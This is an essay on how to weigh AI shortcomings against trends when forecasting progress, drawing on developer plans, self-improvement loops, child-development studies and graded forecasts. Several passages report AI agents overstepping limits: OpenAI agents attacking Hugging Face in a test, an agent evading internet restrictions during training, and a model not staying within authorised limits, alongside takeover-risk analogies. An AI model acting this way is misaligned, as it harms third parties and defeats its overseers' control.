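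Developers can want to solve a problem without knowing how, as OpenAI's history shows. In 2016 it published a list of technical goals that included a household robot and a program with a useful understanding of language. It closed its robotics team a few years later, and one of its co-founders explained that the team had lacked data. It achieved the language goal, for which the internet supplied plenty of examples.

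Developers also have a financial reason to announce ambitious goals, which makes an announcement weaker evidence of what they privately believe. Cunningham and colleagues note that the AI labs' budgets depend largely on investors' expectations rather than current revenue. If investors pay because they believe in a developer's aim, funding and intent overlap as evidence, and counting both counts part of the same belief twice. Still, an aim that began as marketing can bring in money that helps to achieve it.

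The developers' record on earlier targets is mixed. OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026, which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. That month it announced that it had reached the goal, by its own measurements. Over half of its agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026).

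Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. More than a year later, Anthropic said Claude was writing over 80% of its merged code. Amodei was right about the direction but too early on the date, even for his own company. Similarly, OpenAI's March 2028 target is probably good evidence of what the company will work on but weak evidence of when it will succeed.

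### When developers hold back

Developers' intentions can also change, as some of OpenAI's did in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) recounts that the company stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. After an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions in September, OpenAI paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

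In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for coordination on the speed of progress. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, according to ANI. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that a general slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat, although Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns.

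The calls to slow down have hardly affected budgets so far. The four big spenders gave their latest plans at the end of October, more than a month after Amodei's essay. Their total planned spending had fallen slightly, but only because of Microsoft's late deliveries, and they still expected to spend more in 2027. Data centres ordered now will be available whether or not developers pause in the meantime. A pause of a few weeks would therefore delay models but have little effect on the trend. A coordinated pause lasting years would make any forecast based on past growth too high.

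Promises to hold back can also change. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

### AI systems that help to build AI

A model's present abilities are usually only indirect evidence about its successor. The ability to do AI research is an exception, because a model that is good at it can help make the next one better. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

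Claude can do a large share of the work without making progress much faster. If it takes over the quarter of the work that was already going quickly, people still have to do the slow parts. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace, and METR later estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration, which is compatible with that finding.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop could sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. In their model this happens if

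r × e × 6.5 > 1.

Here r, the return to research, is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so r is about 1. The proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the capabilities index is e, and 6.5 comes from the scaling law. The condition then requires e to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

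Suppose better methods make training 1% more efficient, and the next model scores 0.065 points higher on the index as a result. If each point makes research 15% more productive, research effort rises by about 1%, which is enough to make training another 1% more efficient. If each point raises productivity by less than 15%, each round brings a smaller gain than the one before, and the acceleration dies out.

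Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate e, the productivity gain per point, at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about what 9% per point compounds to over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, in which case e is below 9%.

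But 9% is an average over a period when the models were improving fast. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, e would be about 19%, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe e is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

A weaker loop can matter too. With e at 9%, each 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.6%, which leads to a smaller one, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. So in this model, growth in people and chips would eventually produce more than twice as much progress in methods as it would without AI's help, even though the loop could not keep itself going.

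The model leaves out several things that could weaken the loop. More research ideas are of limited use without more chips to test them, and some improved methods may help only in larger training runs. AI may also help with only part of the work. If half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can't improve, even reducing the other half to nothing only doubles efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues think such a partial loop could cause a growth spurt that later stalls. They also think an acceleration is more likely in fields like programming and math than in work that is hard to check.

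This makes some present shortcomings more informative than others. Poor judgement about which experiments to run slows a developer's work on the next model, because people then have to choose them, whereas an inability to count the letters in a word has almost no effect on that work. The evidence on models' research judgement is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the models of 2025. But a later Claude model still fell short in the two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues.

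## Is AI progress like a child growing up?

People who think present failures tell us little often compare AI to a child. A two-year-old can't do algebra, but nobody concludes that she never will. Others compare AI to a tiger cub, to argue that a system which behaves well now may be dangerous later. The first comparison is about how abilities develop, and the second is about how behaviour changes. Psychologists have measured how well people's early abilities and behaviour predict their later ones.

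### From Turing's child machine to Hinton's tiger cub

The comparison with a child is about as old as the field. In his paper on whether machines can think, Turing (1950) guessed that a program would need no more than about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits to pass for a person in conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so at his pace sixty people would need about fifty years to write it, provided they discarded nothing. He suggested instead writing a program to simulate a child's mind, which he hoped would be much simpler, and then educating it.

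Turing proposed the child machine as a way to build a thinking machine, and he didn't expect the first one to grow up successfully. The experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, and then try a different one. This process resembles evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. Proudfoot (2017) describes later work in robotics based on the idea, in which researchers try to build machines that can point, smile and recognise their carer's face.

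Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the comparison with childhood in a forecast of AI progress (Aschenbrenner, 2024). He put GPT-2 at roughly the level of a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, at that of a smart high-schooler. He estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency had each been growing by half an order of magnitude a year, which together makes a factor of ten a year, or 10,000 over four years. Adding the gains from turning chatbots into agents, he expected another jump by 2027 as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

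Some people compare AI to a young animal to warn that its behaviour may change as it grows. Ajeya Cotra compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small and attack its keeper when grown. *ChatGPT is More Like Google Maps Than a Chimpanzee*, an essay by someone who evaluates language models for a living, retells Cotra's story, which it says may be apocryphal, of a primatologist who raised an orphaned chimpanzee as one of the family. After years of friendly contact, something frightened the chimpanzee and it killed the primatologist. Geoffrey Hinton told CBS News in 2025 that we are like the owner of a very cute tiger cub, and should worry unless we can be very sure it won't want to kill us later. He put the chance that AI takes over at 10–20%, which he called a "wild guess", according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute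 tiger cub*.

Hinton assumes in his comparison that the cub will grow, so the comparison doesn't support Aschenbrenner's forecast. Someone could reject either one and still accept the other.

### What a child's test scores predict

In 1928 the psychologist Nancy Bayley began testing about 60 healthy babies in Berkeley, California, and she kept testing those who stayed in the study until they were 18. Scores from the first months of life had almost no correlation with scores at 18. (A correlation of 1 means that one score predicts the other exactly, and 0 means that it is no help.) The correlation with scores at 18 was 0.77 for scores at age six and 0.89 for scores at 12. Averaging several years' tests to even out good and bad days raised these figures to 0.86 and 0.96.

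Later work confirmed that standard infant tests predict later IQ poorly. Robert McCall's 1979 review reported a median correlation of 0.06 between tests in the first six months and IQ at ages 8 to 18. Researchers predicted IQ better by measuring how quickly a baby lost interest in a repeated picture and whether the baby recognised it later. In a 1993 meta-analysis, McCall and Michael Carriger found an average correlation of 0.36 between such measures in the first year and IQ at ages one to eight.

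The longest follow-up comes from Scotland. On 1 June 1932, nearly every 11-year-old at school there, 87,498 children, took the same intelligence test. Ian Deary and colleagues found 101 of them in Aberdeen and gave them the test again at age 77. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.63. The volunteers were more able than average and their scores varied less than the full group's, which lowers a correlation. Correcting for this gave 0.73. A later study of 106 people at age 90 found a correlation of 0.54 before correction.

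If the correlation between a test score and later IQ is r, a prediction based on the test will typically be off by 15 × √(1 − r<sup>2</sup>) points, compared with 15 points for guessing 100 for everybody.

| First test | Later test | Correlation | Typical error in IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 months, standard infant tests | 8–18 years | 0.06 | 15 |
| First year, attention and recognition | 1–8 years | 0.36 | 14 |
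| 6 years | 18 years | 0.77 | 10 |
| 12 years | 18 years | 0.89 | 7 |
| 11 years | 77 years | 0.63 | 12 |
| 11 years | 90 years | 0.54 | 13 |

Children's test scores predict their later scores better when they are older at the first test, even if the gap between tests is much longer. A score at 11 predicts a person's score at 77 better than a score at four months predicts the same child's score at eight. One reason is that standard infant tests record whether a baby sits up, grasps a cube or follows a moving object, while the tests at 11 and 77 both required reasoning with words and numbers. An early score is most useful when it measures the ability we want to predict.

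These correlations are about who ends up ahead of whom. They leave out growth, such as growth in vocabulary, because IQ compares children with others of their own age and the average is 100 at every age. A typical one-year-old says a word or two. Marc Brysbaert and colleagues estimated in 2016 that the typical 20-year-old American knows about 42,000 words, with about 27,000 for somebody near the bottom of the range and 52,000 for somebody near the top. So we can be nearly certain that a healthy one-year-old will learn tens of thousands of words, but we can't tell from her babbling where in that range she will end up.

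Average growth is therefore far easier to predict than individual differences, and what the comparison tells us about AI depends on which we are asking about. Aschenbrenner treats progress across the leading models as average growth. A sceptic who says that language models will level off while some other method goes further is predicting how one child will differ from another.

### The chimpanzee who led at first

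In June 1931, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg brought home Gua, a seven-and-a-half-month-old chimpanzee, to raise alongside their ten-month-old son, Donald. For nine months they dressed and fed the two alike and gave them the same tests. They published the results in 1933 as *The Ape and the Child*.

Gua learned sooner than Donald to eat with a spoon, drink from a glass and respond to spoken requests, and she was much stronger and more agile. As the months passed, Donald overtook her, especially in understanding language and in imitation. Gua never learned to speak, but Donald began to imitate the bark she made when she wanted food.

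A visitor who saw only the first few months, and who knew nothing about either species, might well have expected the chimpanzee to stay ahead. But chimpanzees mature faster than people and stop sooner, so an early lead was a poor guide to which would level off. The experiment couldn't show this on its own, because it followed only one child and one chimpanzee. We trust the conclusion because other people have watched many of both grow up.

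Something similar has happened to methods in AI. On the first ARC-AGI puzzles, the early leader was a program built on hand-written rules, but language models with step-by-step reasoning later left it far behind. Anyone who had picked a method by its early score would have picked the wrong one. This should make both sides cautious, because language models overtook the early leader here, as Donald did, but could themselves be overtaken next time, as Gua was.

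### Nobody has seen a grown AI

We are confident about how a toddler will develop because billions of people grew up before her. We know the order in which children learn to talk, read and reason, roughly when they do it, and where they stop. Without that knowledge, extrapolating from a child's measured growth could badly mislead us. A baby who weighs 3.5 kilograms at birth may double her weight in five months. At that rate, she would weigh 14 tonnes on her fifth birthday. We can reject this forecast without a theory of metabolism because we know roughly how big five-year-olds are.

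No one has seen a fully developed AI, so no one can correct a forecast about it in this way. A rule due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives an idea of how much the missing cases matter. If we start out thinking every success rate equally likely and then see n children out of n learn to talk, the chance that the next one will is

(n + 1)/(n + 2).

After a million children this is 99.9999%. Before the first child it is 50%, which only restates the assumption we started with.

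Childhood is also an awkward model for anyone who expects superintelligence, because children stop growing. Aschenbrenner writes that AI progress "won't stop at human-level", but his scale of school ages ends at about that point. The scale labels the stages AI has already passed but gives no reason to expect another. That reason has to come from the trends in compute and algorithms. Sceptics can't use adulthood as evidence of a limit on AI either, because people level off for biological reasons that don't apply to computers.

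Another difference is that GPT-4 is a new network, not a later stage of GPT-3. Turing distinguished growth from replacement, since he wanted to educate each child machine and also to replace it with a better one. A single training run is more like childhood, and developers can learn from many finished runs, which is why they can forecast a model's loss quite well. Progress from one model to the next depends on someone deciding to pay for it, and each new model can take ten times the resources of the last, a much steeper increase than in the food a growing child needs.

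Describing an AI system by a school age also implies that its abilities arrive in the same order as a child's. Lawfare calls the claim that GPT-4 was as smart as a bright high-schooler the first "leap of faith" in Aschenbrenner's argument. A high-schooler who writes a good essay can also count the letters in a word. Melanie Mitchell observes in The Yale Review that one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but not in AI. Angie Wang wrote in a New Yorker piece about her toddler, which FlowingData quotes, that toddlers are the least likely of anyone to pass a bar exam, yet are plainly much more than machines. A preschooler can learn what a truck is from a few examples, which GPT-2 could not. So "preschooler" describes GPT-2's writing at best, and we can't infer from it what GPT-2's successors will be able to do.

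Critics of AI use children in much the same way. In her essay *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik (2026)), the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik includes a digital child among her stories about AI's present limits. In Ted Chiang's story "The Lifecycle of Software Objects", people raise digital creatures for years as if they were children. In *Raising an AI Teenager*, Stinson quotes one of the carers, who concludes that the common sense people get from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to produce. If that were true of every AI, no AI could grow up faster than a person does.

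Unlike a child, an AI can be copied. About a thousand copies could collect twenty years of experience in a week, if their developers had a good way to combine what each one learned. This would work better for learning to handle objects or answer customers than for learning how a decision turns out ten years later.

Successive AI models may be more like different species than like one child at different ages, since each model is a new system. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander argues that general ability differs between species as well as between people, perhaps as a simple function of the number of neurons. He thinks the intelligence of AI models depends in a similar way on their size and training data, and says he told Marcus so in 2022.

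Neuron counts can mislead even when we compare animals. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted about 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times as many as in a human brain. But nearly all of the elephant's are in the cerebellum, and its cerebral cortex has only about a third as many neurons as ours. Researchers could choose the cortical count as the better measure because they already knew what adult elephants and adult people can do, whereas nobody knows what the AI systems of 2030 will be able to do.

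### Does good behaviour last?

In people, childhood behaviour predicts adult behaviour, though with many exceptions. The best evidence is a study of 1,037 children born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973, of whom 96% were still taking part at the age of 32. Terrie Moffitt and colleagues (2011) combined ratings of each child's self-control between the ages of 3 and 11 from observers, teachers, parents and the children themselves. Among the fifth with the least self-control, 43% had a criminal conviction by 32, compared with 13% of the fifth with the most. The relation held after the researchers allowed for IQ and social class, but most of the children with the least self-control had no conviction by that age.

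A single test is a much less reliable guide to how a child will turn out. In Walter Mischel's marshmallow test, a child of about four can eat one treat now or wait for two. A 1990 follow-up reported correlations of 0.42 and 0.57 between waiting time and scores on the two parts of the SAT, an American university entrance test, but those figures came from only 35 children at Stanford's nursery school. Tyler Watts, Greg Duncan and Haonan Quan (2018) studied 918 children, focusing on the 552 whose mothers had no degree. The correlation with school achievement at 15 was about half as large as in the original work, and it fell by another two-thirds when they adjusted for family background and early ability. Waiting time was even more weakly related to behaviour at 15, and that relationship was seldom distinguishable from chance.

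Even with children, one reassuring test is weak evidence of later behavior. Years of ratings by people who see a child in different settings are better evidence. Developers can collect far more observations of a model than anyone has of a child, but they can't observe how the model will behave with abilities it doesn't have yet.

The strongest part of the cub comparison is that good behaviour is informative only to the extent that the system could have behaved badly. A young cub can't kill an adult, so the fact that it hasn't is no evidence of what it would do if it could. Similarly, GPT-3 never broke into another company's computers, but it lacked the ability. OpenAI's agents had that ability by July 2026, when they attacked Hugging Face during a test.

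Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, asked in 2024 why Cotra had picked a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have done equally well. He accepts that the chimpanzee illustrates how a pleasant youngster might turn out dangerous, but argues that it doesn't show that this is likely, and that the choice of animal determines the conclusion. To estimate a probability, he argues, we should look for all the relevant cases, including those that don't support our view, and work out a base rate.

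Defenders of such analogies replied that analogies reveal disagreements quickly and are easier to challenge when stated openly than when hidden. They noted that Barnett's own picture of the future, in which AIs join our society from the start and learn our concepts, makes readers think of children. Barnett answered that he had labelled it as a picture and hadn't offered it as an argument. The defenders also pointed out that the conversation in which Cotra used the chimpanzee analogy also covered an alternative, AI as a tool like Google Maps. Barnett thought this alternative was too easy to criticize, because few informed optimists think of AI that way.

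His main point still holds despite these replies. Quick communication is a good reason to use an analogy, but it doesn't make a chimpanzee more representative than a dog. We can take his advice and ask why dogs and chimpanzees differ. Dogs are mild largely because people bred from the mild ones for thousands of years. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began doing the same with farmed foxes, letting only the tamest young animals breed. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups were in the tamest class, which sought out human company and whimpered for attention. After forty years, 70–80% were. A bottle-fed tiger cub has been treated kindly, but its ancestors weren't bred for tameness.

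Training an AI is in some ways closer to breeding, since developers adjust all of a model's parameters and can discard versions that behave badly. *ChatGPT is More Like Google Maps Than a Chimpanzee* adds that a lion cub has a lion's instincts from birth, while an untrained model guesses at random, so it has no wild nature for training to hide. This supports comparing AI to a golden retriever rather than a lion. But training can itself produce dispositions that nobody intended, and Turing expected a machine's teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. Belyaev's team could also watch each generation of foxes grow up before breeding foxes that were very different. AI developers can do the same only if abilities increase gradually and they check each model's behaviour before building a much more capable one.

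Stinson uses the child comparison to argue for trust. Parents eventually let teenagers make their own decisions, and an AI brought up well, with rich experience of the social world, might deserve the same freedom. She is describing something like Chiang's creatures rather than today's chatbots. But parents know a lot about how teenagers turn out, and they can usually recognise a teenager's motives because they once had similar ones. We would need other evidence that an AI's good behaviour was likely to last.

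### When a failure is informative

The comparison with a child supports the modest conclusion that how much we can learn from an inability depends on when we would expect the ability to have appeared. We learn nothing about a toddler's future from her failure at algebra, because the toddlers who later become mathematicians fail at it too. But if a ten-year-old has never spoken, that is a sign of a lasting difficulty, because almost every child who is going to talk starts long before ten. We can make these judgments about children because we know when their abilities usually appear.

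We have no timetable for AI. A language model that fails at a task may be like the toddler or like the silent ten-year-old, and we can't tell which from the failure alone. We would need some other sign that success is overdue, such as a score that stays flat as training compute grows.

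## How should shortcomings and trends be weighed together?

The dates in many AI forecasts have now passed. Some forecasters gave too much weight to early progress, and others to the failures of the day.

### Dates that came too soon

Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do every job within twenty years, and Geoffrey Hinton predicted that they would outperform radiologists within five. Neither prediction came true on time. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who then led Google's driverless car project, said his team was committed to making sure his son wouldn't need a driving licence when he became old enough for one in four and a half years. In 2016 Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, so both men were right about where the technology was heading, but their dates were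 years too early.

Famous mistakes are a biased sample of forecasts, because people rarely repeat the dull ones. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts disagreed considerably, and the most common prediction, from experts and non-experts alike, was 15 to 25 years away. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced another of the paper's findings, that experts' predictions looked no different from anyone else's, to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her.

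An honest forecaster could keep predicting a breakthrough about twenty years away, even though this looks like wishful thinking. If the breakthrough has the same chance of arriving each year, the expected wait stays the same until it arrives. On that assumption, someone who in 1962 gave even odds of success within 20 years also gave an 18% chance of no success within 50. Half a century without success counts against that forecaster, but not decisively.

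Published predictions of human-level AI probably also lean early. According to AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, optimists are more likely to become experts in AI, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. A 1970s survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie supports this. It covered about ten times as many people as the known public predictions from before 1980, and most respondents did not expect human-level AI by 2014.

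### Dates that came too late

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with a proven record of successful prediction) collectively gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (Williams, 2026, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*). An AI achieved this in July 2025. If forecasters are well calibrated, about one in 43 of the events they give a 2.3% chance will happen, so this one miss is little evidence that they forecast badly.

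Better-informed people have made the same kind of mistake, however. Zvi reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. He also reports that METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration before it investigated Anthropic and found a speedup of nearly a factor of two.

Cotra gave a range as well as a median when she forecast METR's time horizon for the end of 2026. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40. She soon judged her forecast too low, but Benjamin Todd's November estimate of 30 to 40 hours is still inside her range, so the range may be right even if her median was too low.

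### AI 2027 so far

The scenario that Alexander co-wrote made dated predictions that can be checked. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, estimates that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems, the predicted rise was from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%.

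The overall grade depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gives between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 were about compute, which grew roughly as expected. METR's 80% time horizon has two grades. Progress was slightly faster than the authors' model had implied, but only 66% as fast as the curve on their published graph, which contained an error.

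In August AI Futures Project raised the grade to 70–90%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, now uses 75%. Part of the increase may reflect faster progress in 2026. However, the group had also dropped its oldest predictions from the calculation, including its prediction of mid-2025 test scores, which was one of its clearer misses.

Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. He forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. His group, AI Futures Project, moved its dates later during 2025. Then, within three months, his median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

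An outsider has graded Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast in the same way. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of eight major predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. It lists the other four as still open or too early to grade.

### Test scores and effects in the world

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares AI progress over the year with the median forecasts of 421 people, made at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025. These people were not typical, since half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

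To put the errors on one scale, the last column divides the larger of forecast and outcome by the smaller. For percentages it does this with the odds, so that an error near 100% counts properly. (A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and 90% means 9 to 1.)

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
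| FrontierMath (hard math) | 40% | 40.7% | 1.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 88% | 80.9% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 1.8 |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% | 2.8 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.9 |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 3.2 |

Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters were mostly right about test scores and had mixed results on real-world effects. The last column makes the difference look smaller. The worst error about a test was larger than the error about revenue, and some of the revenue error came from the survey itself, which gave a starting figure several months old.

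The forecasters also underestimated revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would worry. AI 2027 shows the same pattern. Revenue in 2025 was slightly ahead of the scenario, but its largest numerical error was overestimating how much attention the public would pay to AI, and the Chinese government has not merged the country's AI projects as it does in the story. Both sets of forecasts overestimated how strongly the public or a government would react, but revenue exceeded both, so neither supports a general rule that effects lag behind test scores.

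The forecasters underestimated the danger. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high during the year, and it did. Many had doubted that a model could give much help to people without expert training.

### The bet on image generation

A bet forces people to say in advance what would prove them wrong. In June 2022, the image generator DALL-E 2 could draw all the parts of a complicated scene but put them together wrongly. If asked for an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander guessed that a few months of research would solve most such problems. A commenter, Vitor, replied that DALL-E 2 failed because it lacked an internal world model, and that a real solution might be as hard as AI itself.

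Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of the bet. The best image model would get ten tries at each of five prompts, including the fox and a llama with a bell on its tail. Alexander would win if, by 1 June 2025, the model got every detail right in at least one of its ten pictures for three of the five prompts. The stake was $100, though Surge AI, a data-labelling company, gives it as $3,000.

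Three months later Alexander claimed victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Readers objected, and Surge AI's professional raters accepted only one of the five prompts. The llama had no clear bell, and a basketball that should have been red was more orange. He withdrew the claim. In January 2024 the raters accepted two prompts from a newer model, still too few to win. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) showed a 90% forecast of a win in 2023, so many others had been too optimistic as well. On 1 June 2025, ChatGPT's 4o model got all five right at the first attempt, and the agreed judge, the blogger Gwern, ruled for Alexander.

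In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus then conceded that Alexander had won the bet on its specific terms, but denied that the result showed AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts.

The terms of the bet were generous. If a model draws each picture correctly one time in ten, and the tries are independent, it has a 65% chance of at least one correct picture per prompt and a 77% chance of winning the bet. Such a model would not have mastered the task. But it would get all five right at the first attempt only once in 100,000 trials, so the actual result is much stronger evidence than the terms required. Marcus is still right that five prompts don't cover the whole ability. Alexander himself reports that 4o failed on a longer prompt, with a fox, a basketball, a newspaper headline and a raven holding a key.

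Alexander was wrong that the problem would be solved within a few months, but right that it would be solved within three years. Vitor's forecast had looked better founded than one based only on a list of bad pictures, because he offered an explanation of the failure. That explanation might even be true, if image models have since acquired something like a world model, but it didn't imply that the problem would last until 2025.

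### Bayes' rule

How far should a failure move someone who doesn't know whether it will last? Bayes' rule gives the answer most simply in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the shortcoming is lasting ÷ probability of the evidence if it is temporary).

"Lasting" needs a definition, for example that no language model will overcome the shortcoming within ten years. Suppose we start at even odds that a shortcoming is lasting, and then see today's models fail. A lasting shortcoming would certainly show up today, and a temporary one probably would too, say with probability 0.9, because most temporary problems take a while to fix. The new odds are 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11 to 1, so seeing the failure raises the probability that the shortcoming is lasting only from 50% to about 53%.

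Now suppose that developers increase training compute a hundredfold and the shortcoming remains. If such an increase would remove a temporary shortcoming four times in five, a temporary one would survive with probability 0.2, and a lasting one would certainly survive. Survival is therefore 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5, times as likely if the shortcoming is lasting. Starting from even odds, this evidence alone raises the probability that it is lasting to 83%. If we already put that probability at 53%, it rises to 85%.

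The same evidence leaves people far apart if they started far apart.

| Probability of "lasting" at the start | After seeing the failure today | After it also survives the rise in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 38% |
| 20% | 22% | 58% |
| 50% | 53% | 85% |
| 80% | 82% | 96% |

Someone who thinks nine in ten shortcomings are temporary should still bet that this one won't last, even after it has survived a hundredfold rise. If the failure survived another hundredfold rise, though, they would be stubborn not to lower their confidence in that bet again.

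### When a failure should change our minds

The one-in-five figure assumes that somebody was trying to fix the problem, or at least that the added compute should have helped. If neither is true, a temporary failure might survive nine times in ten, and the ratio falls from 5 to about 1.1. Made-up answers are between these two cases. They have persisted for years despite much work on them, but popular benchmarks reward guessing, so their persistence is weaker evidence than it would be if the benchmarks had rewarded "I don't know".

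A known mechanism mostly affects the starting odds. Frozen parameters are a good reason to start well above even odds that a model of today's design won't get better at a job through practice. Vitor had a mechanism too, but nobody had measured whether a world model was present or how much of one the five pictures needed, whereas anyone can check that the parameters don't change. An explanation also deserves more weight if it has already predicted something else correctly. For example, if models miscount letters because they process words in chunks, spelling the word out should help, and it does.

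Forecasts made beforehand matter because failures are easy to select afterwards. Suppose critics list twenty shortcomings, developers raise compute a hundredfold, and sixteen of the shortcomings disappear. Even if all twenty were temporary, we should expect four to remain if each had a one-in-five chance of surviving the increase. But someone who hears about only those four, and starts with even odds that each is a deep limit, will end up 83% confident that it is, since a deep limit would be certain to survive. The sixteen that disappeared show that even odds were much too high.

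### The same test for trends

A rising trend can mislead in the same ways. Suppose we want to know whether time horizons will grow exponentially for another five years or level off in two. The data so far fit both possibilities about equally well, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1, and adding twenty more models from the same period wouldn't change that.

A forecast is more useful as evidence if it was made before the result. The Wharton S-curve's forecast for Claude Opus 4.6 was too low, which is strong evidence against that curve but not against every ceiling. A curve that levels off at a month of work would have fitted the result just as well as one that never levels off. METR's original line was also too low, so the result favoured faster growth but gave almost no evidence about where growth ends.

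Trends that share a cause also aren't independent evidence. A single factor explains most of the variation in models' test scores, so five rising benchmarks are much weaker evidence than five independent trends would be.

Kokotajlo's forecast has a similar problem. AI Futures Project now uses three methods to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, based on time horizons, company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But all three go into the same model of how compute and research grow, and he guessed the inputs for all of them. The group admits it may have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views.

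In the method based on programmers' speed, the group assumes that u − 1 doubles at regular intervals, where u is the factor by which AI speeds programmers up. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were that u is 2, that u − 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to u = 20. On those estimates, u − 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

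The weak point in this calculation is today's value of u. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound, because a METR study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 and METR thought those figures were biased downward. Starting from 1.04, u − 1 has to rise from 0.04 to 19, which takes 8.9 doublings and moves the date to spring 2030. An error in measuring the present can therefore shift the forecast by two years even if the trend is steady.

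### Accepting the direction and doubting the speed

Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, set out a position between the two camps in November 2026. He describes a "superintelligence perspective" in which AI will automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Williams thinks this perspective is right about the direction of each change but doubts its claims about speed and scale. He expects AI to improve itself more slowly, superintelligence to be less powerful and more uneven, and the effects on the world to be more gradual.

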